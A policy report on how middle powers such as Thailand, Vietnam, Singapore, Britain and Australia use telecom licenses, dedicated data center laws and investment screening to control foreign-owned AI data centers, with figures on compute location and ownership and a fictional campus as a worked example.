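# How middle powers use licensing to control foreign-owned AI data centers

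## What a host country can control in a foreign-owned AI data center

An AI data center is a building or campus that holds thousands of specialized chips, along with the power supply and cooling they need. Companies use the chips to train AI models and then to run the finished models for customers, which is called inference. The capacity to do either is called compute, and foreign companies run a large part of it outside the United States. The government of the host country, where the data center stands, uses licenses, investment reviews, building permits and data laws to decide whether the facility opens and on what terms. It has far more control over some parts of the facility than others, and other governments, above all the US, have legal claims on the same machines.

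Many of the hosts with room to bargain are middle powers, which here means states other than the United States and China with enough territory, energy, capital or market to negotiate over AI infrastructure. The term is old in international relations, and scholars have never agreed on its definition. Some apply it to states that rank just below the top in economy, population and armed forces. Others reserve it for states that work through coalitions and international institutions. Neither definition fits AI well, since a small Gulf state with cheap energy and a large investment fund may matter more to a chip buyer than a populous country with a weak grid. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper on states outside the US-Chinese "duopoly", calls their position the "N-2 problem", which avoids ranking them but groups Japan with countries that have no AI chips.

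Middle powers also differ in whether their links to AI production come through their companies or their territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides AI production into 137 elements and records which countries take part in each. Swiss companies supply nine of the elements, but only one is produced or run in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while four are produced or run in Vietnam. Switzerland can therefore put pressure on its own firms, while Vietnam has to deal with foreign firms within its borders. Liu and Turobov add that neither link gives a government control by itself.

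### One campus, six layers

A fictional data center campus in a middle power draws 100 megawatts from the grid. An industrial estate owns the land. The operator, which runs the building, its power and its cooling, is a local subsidiary of a Singaporean group. Two tenants have their own servers in the building. The larger is a US cloud company. The smaller is registered in the host country, but its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, is based in China. Both tenants rent out computing capacity over the network to users who may be in any country and have no physical access to the chips.

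| Layer | Who holds it on the campus | What the host can use | Who else has a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and grid connection | Industrial estate, power utility | Zoning, environmental and grid permits | Almost nobody |
| Building and operator | Subsidiary of the Singaporean group | Operating or telecom license, investment screening | Singapore, through the parent company |
| Chips | The two tenants | Customs and import rules, seizure by court order | United States, through export law |
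| Tenants | US cloud company; Chinese-owned company | Business licenses, limits on foreign ownership | United States and China, through the parents |
| Remote users | Customers in many countries | Duties on tenants to identify and report customers | The users' home governments; the United States, where export rules cover the use |
| Data and models | Mostly the remote users | Privacy and data-localization law, court orders | Home governments of the tenants and the users |

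The two right-hand columns rest on different legal principles, which *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) sets out. The territorial principle gives a state jurisdiction over what happens within its borders, and the nationality principle extends that jurisdiction to its citizens and companies abroad. The host relies mainly on territory, and the tenants' home governments rely on nationality. Both claims can be valid at once, and which one takes effect depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between the governments.

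The host's authority overlaps most clearly with that of the company's home country when it comes to data. The host can require that its citizens' records stay on the campus. But as Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* explains, the US CLOUD Act obliges American providers to hand over data under their control wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to assist state intelligence work both at home and abroad. A US order can therefore reach the larger tenant's records even though they never leave the host country.

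The host has the most control over the items at the top of the table. It can refuse the site or withhold the grid connection, and no foreign court will overrule it. Further down the table, it increasingly has to act through others. A remote user in another country has no license for the host to revoke and may have no office in the host country, so the host can only impose duties on the tenant that rents out the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives such "compute providers" a general role as intermediaries between regulators and AI companies. The building's operator is a weaker substitute for the tenant because it can see how much power each hall draws but usually cannot see the programs that run there.

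Even the most advanced AI developers normally rent their chips. *AI Chip Owners*, a data project by the research group Epoch AI, notes that other companies own the vast majority of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A rule that covers only the owner of the hardware would therefore miss the companies that build the models.

### Why the chips are scarce, and why US law travels with them

Many countries can offer land, buildings and, with more effort, power, but very few companies can supply the chips. Demand for chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and they all compete for the same scarce inputs. The inputs Epoch AI tracks are advanced silicon wafers, the packaging that joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of total AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest,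 according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. All three are US companies. In the data centers that Richardson and colleagues studied, every AI project with public information about its processors used US designs.

Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, but the US can still require a license to ship them from there to, say, Thailand. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. An export license can cover the first shipment, a later re-shipment to a third country, and a transfer between two companies in the same country. If the larger tenant on the campus wanted to sell its servers to the smaller one, it might need permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces these rules.

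Ownership enters here as well. In its rule of October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set a presumption of approval for license applications to the covered destinations outside Macau and Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. It withheld that presumption where the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in one of the excluded places. The two tenants share a roof and a power line, yet under that rule the American one could expect its chips and the Chinese-owned one could not. The host government had no part in drawing the distinction. (BIS changed the terms again in November 2026.)

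To decide which chips fall under control, the rules use a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the TPP formula counts it as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value that any of them gives. Speed gains from skipping zeros do not count.

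Nvidia rates its B300 at about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. Manufacturers count each multiplication and addition as separate operations, while MacTOPS counts the pair as one, so the chip's MacTOPS is 7,500 and its TPP is 2 × 7,500 × 4 = 60,000. On 8-bit numbers it performs about 5,000 trillion operations per second, which would give a TPP of only 40,000, so the higher 4-bit result is used. The older H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. Both chips are far above 4,800, the main threshold in the 2023 rule.

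TPP measures a chip's arithmetic performance but leaves out memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast the chip can run a trained model. The bank MUFG's newsletter *The AI Weekly* (2026) lists one chip with a TPP of 60,000 and another with 15,800. The first has nearly four times the TPP but only 1.7 times the memory bandwidth (8 terabytes per second against 4.8). A host that copied the American threshold into its own license conditions would also leave out memory bandwidth.

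An AI data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, by Epoch AI's rule of thumb, so about 50 of the fictional campus's 100 megawatts go to the chips. That is enough for about 35,700 B300s at 1,400 watts each. Epoch converts chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing their 8-bit speed with that of Nvidia's H100, and by this measure the campus holds about 90,000 H100-equivalents.

### Where the compute is and who owns it

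*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) was the first attempt to map cloud computing for AI worldwide. It used the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, to list every "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centers near a named city. In October 2023 there were 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered the graphics processors used for AI. China had 27 of these AI regions and the United States had 22. Of the nine regions that offered the H100, then the most powerful chip, eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. Thailand and Indonesia had two AI regions each, all using a chip from 2017, and the United Arab Emirates had none.

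Their follow-up, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), widened the census to nine providers with about 70% of the world market. It also distinguished between the country where a data center is located, the country its owner comes from and the country its chip vendor comes from. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports 132 AI-equipped regions in 33 countries, with 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. Nine of the 33 countries had only hardware suited to inference. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* attributes 87 regions to US companies, 39 to Chinese companies and 6 to European companies. At least 61 of the US-run regions are therefore outside the United States, and European companies run at most six of the 27 regions in the European Union.

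In both censuses, a region with a few hundred old chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand new ones. They also leave out private clusters and smaller local providers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records and domestic production, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and some 18% in all other countries. China looked like America's equal by number of regions, but it has only about a seventh as much computing power. The chip count is a much better guide to what a host holds, although customs data miss chips that traders hide.

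Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips from chipmakers' sales, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. By this method, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That puts the world total near 20 million, of which the 100-megawatt campus would have held less than half a percent. The campus's share keeps shrinking, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that new capacity doubles every nine months.

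These ownership figures don't show where the chips are, and they count rented chips as the cloud company's. They also exclude chips smuggled into China and foreign capacity that Chinese firms rent. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If that is right, Chinese developers can use nearly twice as much compute as the ownership figures suggest, and some of the additional compute is in data centers in third countries.

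Richardson and colleagues' data is the most relevant to a host country, because it records both location and company nationality for the same facilities. They searched 193 countries for existing and planned data center projects up to the third quarter of 2024, and found 775 in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. US companies operated 18% of the projects but accounted for 48% of the value, and for 56% of the value among projects with a stated AI purpose. Domestic operators accounted for 11% of the value. The "operator" in this data may be the company that runs the building or the one that sells cloud services from it, so the American tenant on the fictional campus would qualify.

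The US government could claim jurisdiction over an estimated 76% of the world's compute. This adds the 54% located in the United States to the American-operated share of the rest, which is 48% of the remaining 46%. The second digit of the total is unreliable. The 54% comes from a market survey of the largest cloud companies' data centers, while the 48% uses dollars as a stand-in for computing power. In the dataset behind the 48%, 36% of the value had no identifiable operator, and where the operator was known, the American share was about 75%. The search also began by asking for "sovereign compute projects", which may have favored the ones that governments advertise. Still, the direction of the result is hard to doubt, because Epoch found a similar pattern of American ownership using chip sales, an entirely different source.

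### Location, ownership and knowledge of use

A host government that says it wants control over AI data centers may want any of three things. One is to have the chips located on its soil, where local courts have some authority and a foreign government cannot simply cut off access remotely. Governments can pursue this through site approvals, grid connections and laws that keep data in the country. Hawkins and colleagues point out that hosting data centers uses electricity, water and land.

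A host country can also regulate who owns the data center, so that the people who make decisions about it answer first to the host's law. It can do this through license conditions on shareholding and control, which are the subject of Thailand's ownership proposal, or through investment screening, in which the government reviews foreign purchases and can block them. A domestic owner still needs American permission for many chips, so domestic ownership removes only part of the foreign control over the facility.

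The last kind of control is knowing who rents the chips, how many they rent, and what they use them for. Building permits and share registers don't contain this information, so the host needs reporting duties, customer identification and some right of inspection. It can impose these even on a wholly foreign-owned tenant. Without them, the host of the fictional campus could own 51% of the operator and still not know that a remote user was training a large model there.

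## Choosing between telecom licenses and dedicated data center laws

A host government can attach conditions to a data center's license only if a law requires the data center to have one. One way to require a license is to classify data centers as a telecommunications service, which puts them under an existing statute and regulator. Thailand and Vietnam both do this, but the prospects for foreign owners differ greatly between the two countries. The alternative is a law written for data centers, which Singapore's Parliament passed in 2026 and Malaysia is planning.

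### Thailand's type 3 proposal

Thai data centers already come under a type 1 telecom license, the lighter kind. In March 2026 the telecom regulator, the National Broadcasting and Telecommunications Commission (NBTC), disclosed that it was considering moving them to type 3, the class for companies that run telecom networks. Data centers would then face restrictions that the Telecommunications Business Act of 2001 places on type 3 companies. Two of these concern foreigners, according to a law firm's note on the plan, Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Considers Restricting Foreign Ownership of Data Centers* (2026). Foreign shareholders must hold less than 50% of the issued shares. The act also prohibits foreign dominance, meaning foreign control by means other than a majority of the shares, which may include any direct or indirect arrangement that lets a foreigner influence the company's policy,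 management or operations, or the appointment of its directors and senior executives.

Type 3 would also give the NBTC more power to supervise. The Nation's *Thailand eyes stricter data centre licences as market nears 2 trillion baht* (2026) reports that the regulator could set infrastructure standards, inspect operators and obtain information about a data center's customers, including their identity, credibility and any links to illegal activity. Trairat Viriyasirikul, the NBTC's acting secretary-general, cited the market's growth as a reason for these powers. The market is forecast to grow almost 28% a year, from 470 billion baht in 2025 to just over 2 trillion in 2031. In 2025, companies applied for investment incentives for 36 data center projects worth 728 billion baht. Banks and security agencies worry that scam call centers could lease some of this capacity, or that "grey capital"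 could launder money through it. The regulator also wants zoning controls to limit the strain on electricity and water.

There is no clear evidence that criminals run their operations from Thai data centers, as The Nation itself notes. Even if they do, that would justify only part of the proposal. To find scammers, a regulator needs to know who the customers are. A Thai majority among the shareholders does little to help, because a Thai-owned operator can lease a hall to a scam gang as easily as a Singaporean one can. Power and water use don't depend on the shareholders either. The proposal seems to include the ownership limit mainly because the type 3 license already contains it, although Trairat's agency also cites long-term national security, and a Thai majority might make an operator less exposed to orders from a foreign government. More generally, a regulator that borrows a license class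 lawmakers designed for something else takes on all its requirements, and may have to seek an exemption or an amendment to remove the ones it doesn't need.

On March 27 the plan was still at an early stage. The NBTC intended to put a draft before its board, then hold a public hearing and bring the rules into force before the end of 2026. Tilleke & Gibbins called the exact scope unclear and advised companies with existing or planned data centers to prepare for the hearing. The NBTC said the rules were "not intended to block investment". Thailand later froze approvals for new data centers while it worked on national standards, but the freeze doesn't move any company from type 1 to type 3.

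The scope matters a great deal for the fictional 100-megawatt campus. If it stood in Thailand and the new class covered only the company that runs the building, the Singaporean group would have to sell more than half of its subsidiary to Thai investors. They would then own most of a business that supplies space, power and cooling. The chips would still belong to the two tenants, both of which could remain entirely foreign. If the NBTC also counted the tenants as data center operators, the American cloud company would need a Thai majority in its local subsidiary, which is a far bigger demand. Where a cloud company runs its own building, there is no such distinction, and the cap would apply to the owner of the chips either way. (A change of owner can also affect a company's position under US chip export rules.)

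### How much foreigners can own under a 49% limit

A limit of just under 50% on foreign ownership doesn't guarantee local investors at least half of the business, because the local shareholder may itself be partly foreign-owned.

Suppose a foreign group holds 49% of a data center operator directly. A holding company registered in Thailand owns the other 51%. The same foreign group owns 49% of the holding company, and Thai investors own the remaining 51%. The group's total economic interest, meaning its share of the operator's profits, is

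49% + (51% × 49%) = 49% + 24.99% ≈ 74%

The Thai investors' share is 51% × 51%, or about 26%. Adding another such holding company to the chain reduces their share to about 13% and raises the foreign share to about 87%.

The Thai investors have a majority in the holding company, so they decide how it votes its majority stake in the operator. On paper, this gives them control of the business with 26% of the money.

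Whether this structure satisfies the 50% rule depends on how the regulator counts foreign ownership. If it classifies each company separately, the holding company is Thai because it has a Thai majority, and its entire 51% stake in the operator counts as Thai. That leaves 49% in foreign hands, so the structure passes. If the regulator also counts the stake that foreigners hold indirectly through the holding company, the foreign share is 74% and the structure fails. As enacted, the Foreign Business Act of 1999, Thailand's general law on foreign companies, used the first method, treating a locally registered company as foreign only if foreigners held at least half of its capital. If the NBTC applies the same definition to data centers, the layered structure would pass the share test.

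A company with 49% foreign ownership could still fail the test of foreign dominance, which depends on influence rather than percentages. For example, the Thai investors might have bought their shares with a loan from the foreign group and agreed in return to vote as it wishes, or a shareholder agreement might let the group name the chief executive. In either case, the share register would still show 49%, but the foreign group would have influence over management. The company would be more likely to pass if a Thai partner controlled the board, even if that partner took only a quarter of the profits.

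"Influence" is a low bar. Almost any investor with 49% of a company has some say in who sits on its board. Minority shareholders also commonly ask for a veto over large loans or a sale of the business, and under a strict reading, such a veto might count as dominance. A data center's tenants can have influence too, since a single large tenant can account for most of a building's income. On the fictional campus, the American cloud company owns no shares in the operator, but it might insist on its own security procedures and a say in when the operator shuts equipment down for maintenance. For a foreign investor, the NBTC's guidance on dominance could therefore matter more than the ownership percentage.

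### Vietnam's telecom license without an ownership limit

Vietnam's 2023 Telecom Law also classifies data center services as telecom services, in the "value-added" category. According to a September 2025 article by Tilleke & Gibbins, the law defines a data center service as one that lets users process, store and retrieve information over a telecom network by leasing all or part of a data center. Vietnam does not limit foreign investors' shareholdings or capital contributions in these services. Their AI data centers also qualify for special treatment on tax, land and customs, and large projects may get help from local budgets to pay for buildings and equipment.

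The rules for foreign owners depend more on the class a data center falls into within the telecom law than on whether it is regulated as telecom. A Singaporean group could own all of a data center operator in Vietnam but less than half of one under Thailand's type 3. A government that already has a telecom law could create a class for data centers that requires inspection and customer reporting but doesn't cap foreign ownership. Vietnam has good reason to avoid a cap, since Liu and Turobov found in their count of the AI supply chain that most production in Vietnam doesn't involve Vietnamese companies.

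Vietnam's definition of a data center service depends on leasing, so it fits a cloud company that rents out servers more easily than a company that uses its chips only for itself. A developer that trains models in its own facility may fall outside the definition because it may have no customers leasing anything there.

### Singapore's dedicated law

Singapore relied on voluntary standards for years before it turned to a statute. It introduced a cloud security standard in 2013, a plan for greener data centers in 2024, and guidelines on security and resilience in February 2025. Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How told Parliament that such measures had improved industry practice but could not ensure consistent results across the sector, according to AsiaOne's *Digital Infrastructure Bill gives businesses certainty for long-term investments* (2026). Zaidi (2026) reports in *Singapore passes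 Bill to tighten security, sustainability rules for major data centres* that one purpose of the mandatory rules is to prevent another outage like the one in 2023, which disrupted banking, payments and cash machines.

Singapore's government was already drafting the law in February 2026, according to *S'pore announces plans to tighten data centre rules* (Boo, 2026). It consulted the public on a draft from July 1 to July 22 and introduced the Digital Infrastructure Bill on September 8. Parliament passed the bill on October 7 with the support of all MPs. The act takes effect on a date the minister chooses. Operators should expect to need their licenses by mid-2027, according to *Data centre operators seek adequate time to meet green targets* (Lee, 2026), and the authorities will start to finalize the detailed requirements that year.

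The Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), as introduced in September, creates two licenses. The data center license deals mainly with energy and water. The license for "major foundational digital infrastructure", or FDI, deals with security and outages, and covers cloud companies as well as buildings.

| License | Who needs it | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
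| Data center license | Anyone who operates a data center in Singapore, even for its own use | 3 megawatts of computing load | Energy efficiency, regular compliance reports, notice of ownership changes |
| Major FDI license (data centers) | Operators that host other companies' servers or sell cloud services from their own building | 10 megawatts of computing load | Security, backup and recovery plans, incident reports |
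| Major FDI license (cloud) | Companies that rent out computing power, storage or software platforms | S$100 million a year from users in Singapore, averaged over three years | Same as for data centers |

The megawatt figures refer to "critical IT load", the maximum power the building is designed to deliver to its computing equipment, so an operator can't avoid the license by leaving halls half empty. At 1,400 watts each, 3 megawatts would supply at most about 2,100 of Nvidia's B300 chips, and fewer in practice because other server components also use power. The law therefore covers fairly small AI clusters, although it doesn't mention chips. It exempts government data centers on government premises and those that universities dedicate to research.

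Two-thirds of Singapore's roughly 70 data centers cross the higher threshold, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). The authorities didn't name the companies, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run cloud services at that scale.

Under the data center license, each data center's operator is the one party with the most authority over its operating, maintenance and environmental policies. If the fictional campus were in Singapore, the company that runs the building would need both licenses. The two tenants would need neither unless their cloud services met the revenue test.

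The revenue test leaves a large gap for AI because it counts only revenue from users in Singapore. A tenant could fill a data hall with the newest chips, rent them all to an AI developer abroad, and earn nothing that counts toward the S$100 million threshold. The same revenue would count if the developer signed the contract through a subsidiary registered in Singapore. A cloud company with no servers in Singapore, however, would need a license if it sold enough to users there. The test suits a law about outages, because a bank in Singapore suffers equally whether the failed server is at home or abroad. It is much less useful to a government that wants to know who is training large models on its territory.

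### Duties, penalties and industry objections

FDI license holders must protect their services against physical and digital attacks, reduce the risk of interruptions, and keep recovery plans. They must also report certain incidents to the regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Later regulations and codes of practice will set out most of the details. These will be based on the 2025 guidelines, which include protection against fire, flooding and malware, and tighter controls on user access.

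A license holder that breaks the rules can face a penalty of S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. For a cloud company that just reaches the S$100 million threshold, the penalty could be about S$10 million. The maximum fine for operating without a license is smaller, at S$100,000 plus S$10,000 for each day the offense continues after conviction.

For a large operator, the regulator's power over the license is a bigger threat than the fines. IMDA can revoke a license or suspend it for up to a year. It can also lower the computing load at which a data center may run, which would let it reduce a facility's operations without closing it. IMDA has to give at least 14 days' notice and hear the operator first. The operator can ask IMDA to reconsider and then appeal to the minister, whose decision is final under the bill.

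The July consultation drew 25 responses. *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), published by the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), sets out the objections and the government's answers. Respondents generally supported the bill's aims, and their complaints were mostly about cost, timing and being held responsible for things they don't control.

Owners of older buildings were particularly concerned about energy efficiency. The planned measure is power usage effectiveness, a facility's total power use divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment, so 1 is a perfect score. Singapore required 1.25 from the winners of new capacity in August 2026. The American operator Digital Realty has two data centers in Singapore close to 1.3 and one from 2011 above that, according to Lee, and it asked for time to upgrade in stages. The government promised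 further talks before it sets a figure for existing buildings.

Companies that host other firms' servers had a more fundamental objection. They didn't want to be responsible for the security or efficiency of equipment that they don't own and can't decide when to replace. The government largely agreed. The security requirements won't cover customer-owned equipment outside the operator's control. The bill allows efficiency rules for customer-installed equipment, but the ministry won't impose any at first.

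Some respondents thought that a six-month transition was too short. The ministry answered that companies only have to apply within that time, and that those that do can keep operating until IMDA decides. It also agreed to a single channel for incident reports that would otherwise go to two agencies, and to separate codes for cloud companies' own data centers and for buildings that host other firms' servers. Lee reports that the MPs Sharael Taha and Saktiandi Supaat asked in Parliament whether the rules would drive investors to Singapore's neighbors. Tan argued that a clear legal framework gives businesses certainty, but investors will find this more convincing once they have seen the codes.

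### What Singapore requires of foreign owners

The bill does not limit foreign ownership, but it does require disclosure. A company incorporated abroad can hold either license if it has an office in Singapore and at least one suitable director or manager, usually someone who lives there. A data center licensee must tell IMDA within seven days of learning that someone's stake has reached or fallen below 5% of its shares or votes. It must also report any new "indirect controller", meaning someone who can determine the company's policy or whose wishes its directors habitually follow, even if that person owns no shares.

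That definition is close to Thailand's definition of foreign dominance. But Thailand bars foreigners from holding that kind of influence over a type 3 company, while Singapore seeks to identify whoever holds it, regardless of nationality.

Singapore also counts shareholdings much more strictly. It adds a person's shares to those of their "associates", which include any company where the person controls at least 20% of the votes. In the layered structure from Thailand, the foreign group controls 49% of the holding company, so that company is its associate. Singapore would add the holding company's 51% to the group's own 49% and get 100%. The same stake is 49% when counted company by company and 74% by share of profits. Singapore's broad method is tolerable when the only consequence is a letter to the regulator, but an ownership cap based on it would shut out many joint ventures that local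 investors actually control.

Some respondents wanted a higher threshold, because a pension fund with 5% of the shares rarely has any say in how a data center runs. The government refused, arguing that it needs to see who owns important infrastructure and that 5% is a common benchmark in finance, telecoms, electricity and gas. But it offered simpler paperwork for transactions that leave control unchanged.

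The duty has two weaknesses. It applies only to the data center license, so a cloud company that holds just the FDI license has no such duty under the bill. The operator also has to report the change but doesn't need permission first. IMDA can refuse to grant or renew a license if it sees a possible threat to national security, or revoke one in the public interest, but these are drastic responses to an unwelcome shareholder. A different law lets Singapore review investments themselves, and it covers companies that the government designates as "critical", according to Petir's *Parliament passes the Significant Investments Review Bill to protect national security* (2024).

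### Speed and legal certainty

The telecom route should be faster because the statute already exists. Thailand's regulator planned to have working rules within the same year as its March announcement. Singapore will need about 16 months from the first reports of a planned act until operators need licenses, but the bill spent only a month of that time in Parliament. The rest goes to drafting, consultation and detailed rules, most of which a telecom regulator also needs. Using an existing statute could save much more time in a country with a divided legislature, where a new one may take years or fail.

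A dedicated law makes it easier for a company to tell whether it needs a license. An operator in Singapore can check its computing load against thresholds of 3 and 10 megawatts. In March 2026, an investor in Thailand could not tell whether a tenant would count as an operator or how much influence would amount to dominance. The advantage is less clear for the content of the rules. Thailand's ownership limit has been law for years, while operators in Singapore can apply for a license but don't yet have final standards to build to. Singapore's regulator, IMDA, can also attach any conditions it sees fit, to all license holders or to a single company, and change them later, normally with at least 28 days' notice.

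Singapore can also use this flexibility when companies bid for new capacity. Operators often promise clean energy or local investment to win bids, and Singapore can now turn those promises into license conditions. AsiaOne reports that this covers green energy commitments. The ministry says such conditions won't generally apply to existing data centers.

### Reach over tenants

Thailand's proposal would probably give the host country more information about the companies using a data center, since the powers the NBTC wants include obtaining customer information. But an operator can usually name only its direct customers, so the regulator would have to impose a similar duty on those tenants to learn about remote users.

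Singapore can license a large cloud tenant directly, but the license is meant to keep services running. IMDA can demand documents to check compliance, and an operator can't refuse merely because it promised a customer confidentiality. Inspectors can enter premises that the license holder occupies, with its consent or a warrant. They might have more trouble getting into a locked hall that belongs to an unlicensed tenant. None of the bill's standing duties requires operators or cloud companies to report who uses large amounts of computing power, or for what. IMDA might be able to add such a duty as a license condition, because its power to set conditions is wide, but the bill's stated purposes give little support for it.

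The one exception to this limited reach is an emergency, when the minister can order any person or organization to act or to hand over information, including real-time data from computers. Refusal can lead to ten years in prison. The power applies only when a threat to a major service endangers an interest such as national security or the economy. The minister could give orders to an unlicensed tenant during a serious cyberattack, but a large training run that disrupts nobody's service would not by itself be grounds for an order.

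### Trade commitments

Trade agreements can limit both routes. Under the World Trade Organization's General Agreement on Trade in Services, a country that has agreed to open a service sector can't cap foreign shareholdings in it unless it has listed the cap in its schedule of commitments. A move to type 3 could therefore raise the question of how to classify a data center. Thailand may classify it as a telecom business in its own law, but a trading partner could argue that the company inside sells computer services, for which Thailand's commitments may differ. The answer depends on the wording of the schedule and any later trade agreements, many of which also contain security exceptions.

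Singapore's draft bill avoids the problem of a foreign ownership cap, but it still raises trade questions. *Singapore* (2026), from the Digital Policy Alert database, classes the bill as a "local operations requirement". A cloud company that serves Singapore entirely from abroad would need an office there to get a license. Many free trade agreements restrict such requirements for companies selling services across borders, although governments often reserve exceptions. An office and a resident manager are cheap for a company with S$100 million in local revenue, so a dispute over them seems much less likely than one over a forced sale of shares.

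## Screening who owns the data center

Investment screening lets a government judge each foreign buyer separately, whereas an ownership cap like the one in Thailand's type 3 license treats a pension fund the same as a company that answers to a hostile intelligence service. The buyer describes the deal to officials, who look for risks, and a minister then clears the deal, attaches conditions or blocks it. Australia and the United Kingdom both review data center deals this way, and both announced closer scrutiny of them in 2026.

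The main worry is that an owner could misuse its access. Foreign owners of critical infrastructure may give intelligence services a chance to spy or commit sabotage, according to the Australian Treasury's *Guidance Note 8 National Security* (2023). Even if a data center's owner can't read a tenant's encrypted files, it decides who can enter the data halls and who maintains the power supply.

### How Britain reviews a deal

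Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, requires buyers, British or foreign, to notify the government before they take control of a company in any of 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including data infrastructure. Reed Smith's *Key elements of NSIA and application to data center transactions* explains that a buyer must file when its shares or votes pass 25%, 50% or 75%. Small deals are not exempt. A 49% stake, which Thailand's cap could allow, would therefore need approval in Britain if the company falls within one of the 17 areas.

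The Investment Security Unit, a team in the Cabinet Office, handles the filing. It can clear the deal, or the minister can "call it in" for a full assessment. The UK Government's official statement on this power, *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, lists three risks that the minister considers. If the Singaporean group sold its subsidiary on the fictional campus to an investment fund, the "target risk" would depend on what the campus does and whether it stands near a sensitive site. The "acquirer risk" would depend on the fund's past conduct, its backers and any foreign law that could force it to share data. The minister doesn't judge a buyer solely by its country of origin. The "control risk" would be lower for a passive 30% stake than for a full takeover.

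Parliament deliberately left national security undefined in Britain's National Security and Investment Act, but the minister can use the act's power only to protect national security. The minister therefore can't make approval depend on local jobs or a discount on computing time.

The legal time limits look short, but officials can stop the clock while they wait for information. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) gives the actual durations for the year to March 2026:

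| Stage | Legal limit in working days | Median working days |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a mandatory filing as complete | No fixed limit | 11 |
| Clearing the deal or calling it in | 30 | 29 |
| Clearing a called-in deal without conditions | 30, plus 45 if needed | 47 (24 on the official clock) |
| Issuing conditions or a ban | 30, plus 45 if needed | 97 (69 on the official clock) |

The medians add up to an expected wait of about 137 working days, or more than six months, for a buyer whose deal is subject to conditions. The minister and the buyer can also agree to extend the assessment beyond the 75 days.

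The UK government reviewed 1,220 filings that year and cleared 95.6% of them at the initial stage, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). It called in 60 deals and issued nine final orders, which can impose conditions on a deal, block it or reverse it. Only one of the nine blocked a deal outright. Dechert links three of the nine to data infrastructure.

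A buyer that skips a mandatory filing risks a void deal, up to five years in prison, and a fine of £10 million or 5% of its global turnover, whichever is greater. The government also looks for unreported deals, which led to six of the 60 call-ins. It can call in an unreported deal up to five years afterward, but must act within six months of learning about it.

The British government used almost all of the six months it had to call in the purchase of a British chip company, Future Technology Devices International, for review. According to Clifford Chance's *UK High Court upholds NSIA order to divest on national security grounds* (2025), officials were asking the company about one possible Chinese buyer when they learned, on May 23, 2023, that a different buyer already had majority control. The minister called in the deal on November 22, one day short of six months later, and ordered the buyer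 to sell its shares in November 2024. The High Court upheld the order.

### Which British data centers are covered

Under the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on notifiable acquisitions*, the present rules cover a data center company only if it handles data for listed public authorities, or provides a place where telecom networks connect with each other or with submarine cables. A subcontractor is covered only if somebody has told it that it is handling a public authority's data.

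The guidance includes an example very similar to the fictional campus. A data center rents space to a web-hosting company, which keeps a public authority's data on its servers there. The data center has no contract with the authority, and nobody has told it about the arrangement, so a buyer of the data center doesn't have to file. Similarly, a ministry could keep its records with the American cloud tenant, and the operator could change hands without a filing. A campus that only trains models for private companies would normally be outside the category.

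In March 2026 the government decided to close most of this gap. It will add all data centers that a company operates for others, along with some cloud and managed service providers, according to the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), its response to a 2025 consultation. Some respondents asked for a minimum size to spare buyers of unimportant data centers from filing. The government refused because a small data center can be critical to an important service, and because one investor could collect many small ones without crossing the threshold. Singapore, by contrast, set size thresholds for its licenses.

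The change needs secondary legislation, which the government intended to put before Parliament but had not yet done so as of July 2026. Even then, the phrase "third-party operated" suggests that the category will exclude a company that runs a data center only for its own AI models. Vietnam's definition has a similar gap.

### Australia's broader filing duty

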